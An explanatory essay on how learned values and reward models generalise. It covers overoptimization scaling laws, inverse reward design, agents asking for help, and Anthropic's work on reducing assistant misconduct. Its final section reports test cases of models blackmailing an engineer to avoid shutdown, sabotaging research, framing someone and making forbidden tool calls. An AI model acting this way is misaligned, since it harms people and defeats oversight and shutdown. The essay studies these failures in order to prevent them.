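In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how true value changes as optimization continues. To stand in for true value, they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which they called gold scores. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the large model's comparisons between a language model's answers. They then optimized against the small models and tracked the gold score.

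One method of optimization was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. For both, the researchers measured the distance from the original language model by the KL divergence, the average of

log(new probability of an answer / old probability)

over the answers the optimized system gives. It is thus an average logarithm of the kind of ratio that appears in the density-ratio bound. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

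best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d).

α reflects how much true value optimization adds, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance where it peaks.

If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25, with about 1,400 candidates. It is still 1.16 at 60,000 candidates and reaches zero only at about 200 billion. The gain falls slowly because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, so the system can move much further from where it started.

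Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. If the reward models' errors were only ordinary independent noise, the chosen answers would score lower than predicted because of the optimizer's curse, but the gold score would still rise whenever the predicted score rose. It fell instead, so Gao and colleagues attributed most of β to failures outside the training distribution. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size.

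The formula also gives an estimate of what fresh feedback is worth. If developers retrain the reward model k times at equal intervals along the way, the gain rises by

β × d × log k,

provided that α and β stay the same each time. Gao and colleagues did not test this. Nor did they test people, and they warned that reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble human judgement. Their setup also leaves out cases where the labels themselves are wrong, as when a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. And they thought that their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so a more capable system might break the pattern.

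*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true value. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as an answer's length, but correcting for length did not eliminate the over-optimization.

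Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have now proposed one. In their theory the true values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can gain much more than

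σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM))),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds log(pM), moving further from the original system adds risk but no true value.

This is close to a rule for setting the size of a trusted region. If p is near 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the KL divergence worth using and raises the achievable gain by 41 percent. Doubling the gain achievable with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion. In best-of-n sampling, the number of candidates can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

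Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter judge, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured the peak gain on 128 new requests, with 8,192 answers to each. With error-free labels, the square root of log M explained at least 97 percent of the variation in the peak. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fit almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the peak grows slowly with M. They located each peak using the judge's scores, which a developer wouldn't have, and they left human preferences and the training of a language model to future work.

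### New requests, domains and preferences

Optimization produces new answers, but requests and what people want from them can also change. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust to different preferences about the same task. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four requests, each designed so that only one answer suited it. For example, a terse definition of armed robbery suits someone preparing legal documents, while a chatty explanation suits a workshop for teenagers. Each request also came in two other wordings.

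Zhou and Li tested 24 combinations of model and scoring method. The table shows some of the results, in percent:

| Reward model | Picks the better of two | Picks the best of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, trained to give scores | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank the answers | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted to rank the answers | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
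| Qwen2.5-7B, scored by its probability of calling an answer good | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to grade each answer from 1 to 10 | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 25 | 0.2 |

A model that ranked the four answers in the same order for every request would also score 50 and 25 percent, because each answer is right for one request. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored 50.0 and 25.2 percent. The best models adjust to the person asking, but they still pick the wrong answer out of four about half the time. Changing the wording but not the preference changed the Skywork model's ranking in 42 percent of cases.

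The subject affected accuracy less. The Skywork model picked the better of two answers 73 percent of the time in chat and safety, 68 percent in writing, and 66 percent in mathematics and coding. Zhou and Li suggested that mathematical answers are harder to tell apart because they leave less room for differences of style. If so, the lower score may have little to do with distance from the training data.

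RMGAP also doesn't show how much accuracy the reward models lost, because it has no comparable score on requests like those in their training data. Language models wrote all the requests and answers, though Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the data by hand. They did not check whether a reward model with a higher score trains a better assistant.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reward models for tasks such as mathematics and coding, gives a broader list of harmful shifts. Performance can fall when the questions come from a new domain or have a different level of difficulty. It can also fall when the reasoning in the answers has an unfamiliar format, so a reward model may fail even on a familiar question.

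Some reward models write a critique before giving a score, which might help them generalize better by letting them reason about a new case. Liu and colleagues concluded that such models typically outperform score-only models built on the same language model in some reasoning tasks, and that poor generalization is a problem especially for score-only models. In RMGAP, the best score-only model, a Skywork model trained specifically to predict preferences, was about as accurate as the best prompted general-purpose language model and much more consistent. Because the models' training differed, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning in words. When ranking the answers, Qwen3-235B scored 71 percent in mathematics and coding, compared with 66 percent for the Skywork model, but 66 percent in writing, compared with 68 percent.

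The scoring rules also disadvantaged the prompted models somewhat. The test shuffled the four answers before each ranking, so part of the inconsistency may come from the order of the answers rather than the wording of the request. When a model gave two answers the same grade from 1 to 10, the tie counted as an error.

### Predicting survey answers

The results from human data are more encouraging for new questions. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a language model to reproduce the distribution of Americans' answers to multiple-choice survey questions, such as the percentage who called education spending a top priority. Jo measured error by how much of the predicted distribution would have to move, and how far along the scale of answers, to match the real one.

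The average error was 0.22 before training. After training, it was 0.12 on the questions used in training and 0.13 on unseen questions, so nearly all of the improvement carried over.

Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. Nearly every combination brought some improvement, but the amount varied a lot. Training on politics or COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions, and training on technology companies and AI helped most with questions about the culture around technology. A designer who didn't know how the topics were related could hardly have predicted where the model would improve most.

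The improvement carried over less well to new questions when people could answer freely. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books. The share of predicted probability that the model misallocated fell by 14 percentage points on training questions but only 7 on new ones. As a side effect of this training, the model broke off about a third of the time when asked for a story, and its jokes tended to lack a punchline.

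This is a small, single-author workshop study of a model with 1 billion parameters. Jo split the survey questions randomly between training and testing, so closely related questions may appear in both. The questions concern issues the respondents already knew about. The study therefore supports using such a model to fill gaps between recorded opinions, but it provides little evidence about states in which nobody has lived.

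### Why average accuracy is not a region of validity

Suppose a reward model picks the better of two answers 70 percent of the time on a benchmark. It might be this accurate on every kind of request, or it might always be right on 40 percent of requests and guess on the rest. In the second case, an agent could rely on the model for some requests, but the average doesn't show which ones. Accuracy also counts every mistake the same, whether the two answers are almost equally good or one of them would get somebody killed.

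A reward model's region of validity also depends on how hard the agent searches. A model that ranks 8,192 answers perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first, gets 99.98 percent of all pairs right. An agent that draws two answers at random and keeps the one with the higher score will choose the worst answer about once in 4,096 tries. An agent that scores all 8,192 and keeps the highest will choose it every time, so the model is accurate enough only for the first agent.

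The peak of an over-optimization curve comes closer to being a boundary, because optimizing past it reduces true value. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a KL limit measured for one method doesn't apply to the other. KL divergence is also an average, so a system can stay close to its original behaviour on most requests and depart from it completely on a few.

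Liu and colleagues recommend testing reward models the way developers will use them, for example by checking the quality of the answers they select. To find how far a reward model can be trusted, developers could have people rate the answers selected by increasingly wide searches, and stop when the ratings no longer improve. This is fairly safe for written answers, because people can read a bad one without acting on it.

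## Experiments with agents that estimate the limits of their own value model

A household robot's mistakes are riskier to learn from than a language model's, because the robot has already acted by the time anyone rates them. The robot would be safer if it could tell where its value model stops being informative, and then avoid those states or ask a person. Researchers have built agents that try to do this, mostly in small simulated worlds. Many of these agents keep several value functions that fit the data and become cautious in states where the functions disagree.

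In the heated flat example, the straight line and the bent curve agree up to 24 degrees but differ by 48 points at 40 degrees. An agent that holds both functions can treat this disagreement as a warning that its value estimates may be wrong at those higher temperatures.

### A written reward as evidence about the training environment

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a designer who writes the reward function herself. She pictures some situations and makes sure that the function leads to good behaviour in them, so it is good evidence of what she wants in those situations but poor evidence of what she wants in others. Inverse reward design uses the written function and the environment she wrote it for to infer which functions she might have meant.

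Suppose the designer of the heating agent writes the straight line as its reward and tests the agent in a building where the boiler can't go above 22 degrees. The agent picks 22, and she is satisfied. It would also have picked 22 if she had written the bent curve, so it should assign both functions equal probability, even though she wrote only one of them.

The method assumes that the reward for a path is a weighted sum of the path's features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Let φ be the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. The probability that w are the weights the designer really meant is then

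P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × e^(β · w·φ) / Z(w).

P(w) is the agent's belief before it saw the written reward. The product w·φ is the value of the training behaviour if w is right, and β is how good the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward function the designer could have written, using the behaviour each would have produced in training. Dividing by Z(w) stops the agent from favouring weights that score all behaviour highly.

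Suppose one of the features is the number of lava squares, and the training environment has no lava. The lava count is zero in φ and in every term of Z(w), so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero. The lava weight the designer wrote down couldn't have affected the behaviour she checked, so the agent learns nothing from it. If the agent's initial beliefs about lava were independent of its beliefs about other terrain, the calculation doesn't change them.

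Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible reward function. One approximation uses only a sample of these functions. Another treats the training behaviour as β demonstrations and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to them. A written reward therefore has much the same gaps as demonstrations from the same environment.

### Planning with an uncertain reward

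An agent can ignore its uncertainty even after calculating it. Suppose a lava square is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, and a dirt square is worth −1. The average for lava is 0, so an agent that maximizes the average prefers lava to dirt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sampled reward functions from the calculated distribution and had the agent choose the path with the best worst-case reward.

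The agent can find the worst case for a whole path or for each step separately. Suppose one sampled function gives lava −10 and ice +10, and another gives the reverse. A path over one square of each is worth 0 under both functions, so it looks harmless. Taking the worst value for each square instead gives −20. The step-by-step method was substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested this was because a sample may not contain a single function that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain.

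Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose action A is worth 5 and action B is worth 3 under one function, but A is worth 1 and B is worth 2 under another. The worst cases are 1 for A and 2 for B, so the agent picks B. Adding 4 to both values under the second function doesn't change their ranking under that function, but the worst cases become 5 for A and 3 for B, so the agent picks A.

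One remedy is to set the value of the starting state to zero under every function, so that a very uncertain agent tends to stay where it is. Another is to set the value of typical training behaviour to zero, so that the agent defaults to behaving as it did in training. The second remedy did best in the preliminary comparison, probably because the test maps resembled the training map. The choice of reference point determines what a value learner does when it doesn't know what to do, and the data can't show which choice is right.

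### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. They measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered lava and compared it with the share for a robot that took the written reward literally.

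In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. In a variation, it had two sensors that agreed during training, but at test time one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The designer might have meant to reward either sensor's reading, so the cautious robot headed for squares that both sensors read as the target. Inverse reward design reduced entries into lava in both versions.

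The harder versions had no lava feature. For each square, the robot received 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer valued the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, and had forgotten that lava might exist. In one version, she fitted a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to those values, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. The robot still avoided lava about as well as in the simplest version. Many other weighted sums would have produced the same behaviour in training, and some gave lava's unusual numbers a very low value.

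In the other version, the designer trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and assigned her values to the labels. All the robots did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava, so it had a good chance of labelling at least one lava square as a target, which attracted the literal robot. The cautious robot was also looking for weighted sums of the 50 numbers that would explain the training behaviour, but that behaviour followed the classifier's labels, which aren't a weighted sum of those numbers. It therefore had to find a good approximation and work out its uncertainty at the same time.

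Lavaland suits a cautious robot because 95 percent of each test map is familiar and the robot can usually find a way around the rest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. They also warned that the method can't be expected to work unless the candidate reward functions include a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, if the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would come close to the true reward.

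### Asking the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be the way to handle the pot of gold. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues let the agent ask such questions. In their example, Alice is programming an assistant to buy flights. She adjusts its reward until it picks the best flight in training, a $7 nonstop one, but forgets to penalize overnight flights. Her final reward function shows only which training flight she likes best. The assistant therefore offers her two flawed reward functions, one that would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, and the assistant learns that she would pay $2 more to avoid flying overnight.

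Questions about second-rate options can reveal much more than the final choice. With ten candidate functions, naming the best has ten possible outcomes, but comparing pairs can reveal any of 3,628,800 orderings. The agent chooses the question with the largest expected information gain,

uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the true reward were known.

Subtracting the second term stops the agent from asking questions that are unpredictable only because the person would answer them at random.

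Mindermann and colleagues tested this on choices among 100 flights with 20 features each, and in a grid world with 20 hot or cold objects. As few as five questions with small sets of options, even randomly chosen ones, led to better choices in new environments than the original method did. Choosing informative questions helped further. But the designer was simulated, and the agent knew exactly how reliable her answers were. Mindermann and colleagues also acknowledged that their agent can't learn the value of a feature that is absent from the training environment, as lava was in Lavaland.

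In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) collected the environments an agent met in use and asked a simulated person about them in batches. The agent planned cautiously between batches. It identified the person's reward function after 30 answers with five environments per batch, and after 10 answers with ten environments per batch. When the questions covered a single environment, the agent came close to the best performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the function.

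In another experiment, each of six batches introduced new features and supplied ten answers. The agent reached the best performance after about 40 answers, before the features reserved for the last two batches had appeared. This was probably because it had a fixed list of candidate functions, each with a weight for every feature. Once it had used the early features to rule out enough candidates, it could infer the weights of the unseen features from the candidates that remained. A real agent wouldn't have such a list, so the experiment provides little evidence about features that nobody foresaw.

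Liampas also measured how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. One of his planners scored each state by its average reward minus a multiple of the variance across the candidate functions. It took safer routes but earned much less while the agent was uncertain, and caught up only when the agent was almost sure of the reward. Liampas calls the tendency to ignore good options because they are uncertain "blindness to success". A large multiple can even make the agent choose a harmful action. With a multiple of 100, an action with an average reward of 10 and a variance of 1 scores −90, so the agent prefers a certain loss of 50, which scores −50. Planning for the worst case avoids this error, because a certain loss of 50 is still worse than an action whose worst outcome is slightly below 10.

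### Asking about dangerous states without visiting them

An agent that learns about a hazard such as lava only by encountering it may learn too late. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method in which the agent asks a person about imagined behaviour instead. The agent generates scenes using a model of how the world works, usually learned from recorded behaviour. The person labels what happens in each scene as good, neutral or unsafe, and four neural networks learn to predict the labels.

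One example is a train heading towards people on a track. Suppose the training data contain only junctions where one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. Someone who wants to minimize deaths and someone who refuses to divert a train towards anybody would then make the same choice at every junction. To tell them apart, the agent has to invent a junction where both tracks have people on them and the current track has more.

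ReQueST searches for the scene that maximizes

usefulness + λ × log(probability of the scene under the world model).

A scene can be useful because the four networks disagree about it, because they predict a very high or very low reward for it, or because it differs from earlier scenes. Scenes with a high predicted reward let the person catch the reward model's mistakes before the agent acts on them. The setting λ controls how realistic the scenes have to be.

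In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a small square map without falling into a trap. It started near the lower left corner in training and at the upper right corner, close to the trap, in the test. The initial demonstrations went up and to the right towards the goal, so the reward model at first predicted even higher rewards further in that direction. ReQueST generated scenes in the upper right corner, and the simulated user labelled them as neutral. The final model recognized every unsafe state, and the agent never fell into the trap. Methods limited to queries about behaviour in the training environment recognized no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time.

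This shows that an agent can learn about a danger without visiting it, if it can already represent that danger. For this test, Reddy and colleagues programmed the rules of movement into the world model, and a scene could place the agent anywhere on the map. In another test, a classifier trained on the handwritten digits 5 to 9 also had to recognize 0 to 4, but the model that generated the images had been trained on all ten digits. A robot that had to learn its world model by exploring could enter unsafe states, though Reddy and colleagues suggested using safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead.

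Unrealistic scenes were essential in the trap test, but fully realistic ones worked best in a car-racing game where training and test conditions were the same. Reddy and colleagues noted that unfamiliar scenes can be hard for a person to interpret and label. They also pointed out that the user can decide when to stop by looking at the scenes on which the networks still disagree. If the user finds those scenes easy to label, the model has more to learn, but if the user finds them ambiguous, the user's own values may be unsettled there.

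### Why several networks can share a mistake

ReQueST's four networks form an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. Reddy and colleagues trained them on the same data and varied only their random starting points. They measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed, but also asked about scenes chosen purely for novelty, partly because the uncertainty of neural reward models is hard to estimate.

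An ensemble can detect only the errors on which its members differ. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part with standard deviation s and an individual part with standard deviation i. For k members, the typical error of their average is

√(s² + i²/k).

The members' disagreement depends only on i. With five members and both s and i equal to 1, the typical error is about 1.1, but an agent that assumed the errors were independent would estimate it at 0.45. With 100 members, the agent would estimate 0.1, but the actual error would still be about 1, so adding members makes the agent much more confident while hardly improving its accuracy.

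The five reward models in McKinney and colleagues' two-room world probably overrated different squares, which may explain why averaging them worked. But five models that all fitted a straight line to the ratings from the heated flat would agree perfectly and share the same error.

Shared errors arise easily in neural networks. According to *Agree to Disagree* (2022), ordinary training makes image classifiers rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label, and they fail where that feature stops being reliable. Training the classifiers to disagree with each other made them use other features and improved their accuracy on new kinds of images. An ensemble trained this way is more likely to contain a model that uses the right feature, but someone or something still has to identify that model.

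### Hypotheses that new observations pull apart

Aligned AI, a company that Armstrong co-founded, has applied a similar idea to concept extrapolation. One of its tests used pictures of smiling faces with the word "happy" on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". A classifier could learn to go by either the word or the face. Given unlabelled pictures that combine a smile with "sad", it should produce both interpretations instead of silently keeping one.

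Armstrong explained to AXRP why the unlabelled images matter. Suppose a classifier learns from images that show one digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. For a computer there are hundreds, because every curve of every digit predicts the label. If new, unlabelled images show a zero above a one, the useful features to consider are the top digit and the bottom digit. If the new images instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, different features matter. The agent can therefore use new observations to decide which of its many hypotheses to keep.

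The company's main test with an agent used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that agents trained this way learn to move right instead of seeking the coin, and often run past it when it is somewhere else.

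Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, gave an agent unlabelled images from 50 levels with the coin in other places. The company's proprietary algorithm, ACE, compared these with the training levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two. In another version, a person looked at one image for each candidate and chose the right one, which provided a single bit of information. That agent then practised on the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. The company's own results on 50,000 further levels were:

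| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent did slightly better than the one that just moves right, possibly because it avoids monsters and lava. In one level, the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

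Because there were so many levels, the random choice of levels accounts for only about 0.2 percentage points of variation in the results. But Armstrong and colleagues gave only one figure for each agent, so we don't know how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. They also didn't test an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, which would have shown how many of the remaining misses were due to poor play. Nobody outside the company can inspect the algorithm from the published description.

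A simpler solution, if designers know what will change, is to vary it during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for agents to find them anywhere. ACE is meant for cases where nobody thought to vary the coin's position, but it first needs examples of the new situation. Fortune (2023) reported that Armstrong had seen good progress with half as many examples, and that the company hoped eventually to need none.

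### Inferring the purpose behind a demonstration

A robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush may later see modelling clay, a toothbrush and a scrubber. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses GPT-4o to work out which of these the person who demonstrated the task would want packed. The language model compares the demonstrations with other behaviour in the same scenes and infers the person's unstated purpose, such as "pack art supplies". It then matches each new object to a training object with the same role, or marks it as irrelevant. The robot keeps using its old reward function and treats the clay as if it were the paintbrush.

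This is one way to obtain the distance measure that the theorems on asking for help assume. A scrubber is close to a paintbrush in appearance, and a toothbrush is close to it in name, but clay is closer to it than either when the purpose is to pack art supplies.

The tests covered four robot-arm tasks, with more than 50 new objects in simulation. They measured how often the method could tell which of two movements a person would prefer, using a known reward function in place of the person. GIFT improved on the next-best method by 20 percent in the two more complex tasks and by 7 percent in the two simpler ones. A language model that matched the objects without first inferring a purpose did worse, largely because it missed relevant objects. Trials with a real arm also went well.

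GIFT extends the region in which the robot's reward is useful, but it doesn't identify where that region ends. It treats every new object as either a familiar one or a distraction. If it matched an open jar of turpentine to a paintbrush because both are art supplies, the robot would pack the jar with the sketchbooks. Amin and colleagues acknowledged that GIFT doesn't yet measure its confidence or decline to act when uncertain. They ran each matching ten times and kept the most common answer. Disagreement among the ten answers could serve as a warning, but all ten would come from the same language model and could share its mistakes.

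### When disagreement is a usable alarm

Disagreement among hypotheses is most useful when at least one of them is close to the truth and the agent can perceive what is new about a state. The Lavaland experiment with the 50 raw numbers met both conditions. The classifier's labels made it harder for the agent to perceive that lava was new, because they described it as one of the familiar kinds of terrain.

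In one experiment, Mindermann and colleagues tested an agent whose list of candidate reward functions was too narrow. The true reward depended on combinations of features, but the agent considered only weighted sums of single features. Its uncertainty became low, but its choices in new environments remained poor. The answers to its questions had ruled out nearly all the functions on its list, so it became confident in one that was wrong. Low uncertainty after many questions therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned the right values.

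A list can also be too broad, because contrived exceptions fit the past as well as sensible values do. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, gave the example of a wish for a high bank balance that reverses the next time the record of Bitcoin transactions grows, which happens almost every day. If an agent took such hypotheses seriously, the alarm would never stop. Armstrong would ignore a reversal unless the person's behaviour gave some evidence of it. That seems right, but it makes the alarm depend on someone's judgement about which hypotheses are reasonable.

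If reasonable hypotheses disagree about a state's value and the disagreement affects the agent's choice, the agent has good reason to stop or ask. Their agreement justifies going ahead only if the agent's training gave them a real chance to differ. Developers can check this by withholding from training a kind of state whose value they know, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did with lava, and counting how often the agent stops or asks when it meets that kind of state. They should also count how often it does so needlessly in familiar states. This test covers only the kinds of state that developers think to withhold, so an agent that passes could still miss a kind of change that nobody anticipated.

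## Experiments on how trained values carry over in language-model assistants

Researchers could examine the reward function of the agents in those small worlds, for example to see what score it gave a square of lava. An assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT has no separate reward function to examine. Its developers may have used a reward model in training, but the finished assistant is a single network that produces text, and its knowledge of values is stored in the same parameters as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry. Researchers therefore infer its values from how it behaves in situations they set up.

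Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also applies to assistants, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of values and ways of acting on them. An assistant that blackmails someone may judge blackmail acceptable in the circumstances, or judge it wrong and do it anyway. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites a benchmark in which models under pressure to meet performance targets recognized their own actions as unethical in up to 93.5 percent of cases. Bad conduct in a new situation therefore doesn't show that the assistant's grasp of values has failed. We can learn a little more from good conduct, since an assistant could hardly behave well in many varied situations without some idea of what people approve of, but it may also have recognized that it was being tested.

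### From chat to tool use

In a chat, a person reads the assistant's answer and decides what to do with it. Developers also run the same models as agents, in a program that gives them emails, files and web pages and carries out the commands they write (tool calls). Agents may face familiar moral questions, but in states that are new to a model trained on chats.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, illustrate the difference between answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent with the example of a model that is about to be replaced by a newer version. A questionnaire describes the situation in a few sentences, mentions that the model could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. An agent would find the news in one email among lunch plans, office gossip and a fire safety policy, and nobody would mention that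 it could copy itself. It would also act over many steps, each of which might look harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that safety training has the same weakness as the questionnaires, because it mostly compares short answers to short requests. They concede that the evidence is preliminary.

Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools in fields such as pharmacy, law and finance, and asked for things the models should not do, such as pulling patients' records. Every model sometimes made the forbidden tool call and then refused in words. Even when the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorized, this happened in 219 runs. Those runs measure how unreliable the refusals were, not how dangerous the models were, because a model that never refused would have none. Changing the wording of the instructions shifted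 the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and 57 for the most affected.

Anthropic found the same gap in its own training. In 2025, it reported that models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 behaved this way. Nearly all the data meant to make the model helpful and harmless consisted of ordinary chats without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used Claude for chatting.

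Kutasov and colleagues considered two other explanations, that the safety training had accidentally rewarded misconduct or that training for other skills had caused it. They rejected both largely because misconduct kept falling during later reinforcement learning. They think that in situations where the model has had little safety training, it falls back on what it learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the test gave the AI system a name other than Claude.

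### Near-copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misconduct in Claude Sonnet 4 by training it on situations like those in the tests. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, kept only those in which it declines, and fine-tuned the model on them (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples). In three tests, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, the rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

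The researchers then produced new answers with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about an AI agent's role and to work openly within established rules. They removed the instructions before training, so the model was trained only on the better answers. The assistant in these transcripts again declined, but it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. Misconduct fell to about 3 percent after this training.

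A third dataset moved the dilemma from the assistant to the user. Someone could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. The assistant has no tools and nothing at stake. The amounts of data are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process:

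| Training data | Amount | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Near-copies in which the assistant declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More near-copies with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of the answers | not given | 19% |

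The advice data matched a set of near-copies 28 times its size, and did better on a separate, broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had already released, was trained on near-copies and hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used the newer methods. A developer who had looked only at the blackmail test would have trusted Sonnet 4.5 too much.

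The last row of the table comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one step of a procedure to see how much it mattered. Claude had written the advice in several stages. Skipping the stage that improved the users' questions raised misconduct only to 2 percent, which is within the margin of error. In the final stage, Claude reread each conversation beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. Skipping that stage raised misconduct to 19 percent, so the choice of situation achieved very little without careful answers.

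The results fit what the theory of identifiability predicts. An assistant that declines to blackmail may care about the victim, may have learned to avoid blackmail in stories about office email, or may not have noticed the opportunity. Ten thousand refusals are compatible with all three explanations. A stated reason rules out some of them, provided that training on stated reasons changes the reasons the model acts on as well as the reasons it writes.

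### Documents that explain the values

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the values before the model had learned to behave as an assistant. They started from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and trained it on synthetic documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI systems, then on a small set of general conversations. With a large collection of both documents and stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. These figures can't be compared with those in the table, because they cover only one test and come from a model with much less safety training.

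Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggests that they had learned more than how to recite it. But even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself. The reduction in misconduct lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness, at least in a smaller model.

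Another experiment kept the wording of harmful requests from chat training but added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools irrelevant to the requests. Misconduct in the tests then fell somewhat faster during reinforcement learning. Because the requests themselves were unchanged, part of the difficulty in moving from chat to tool use may come from features unrelated to values.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic project on openly available models, illustrates the problem of identifiability using chats in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie and expresses similar tastes. The assistant might value what is affordable, or what is American, or it might have no views beyond cheese. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents that explained the tastes by affordability and another on documents that explained them by attachment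 to America, then fine-tuned both on the same chats. Afterward, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

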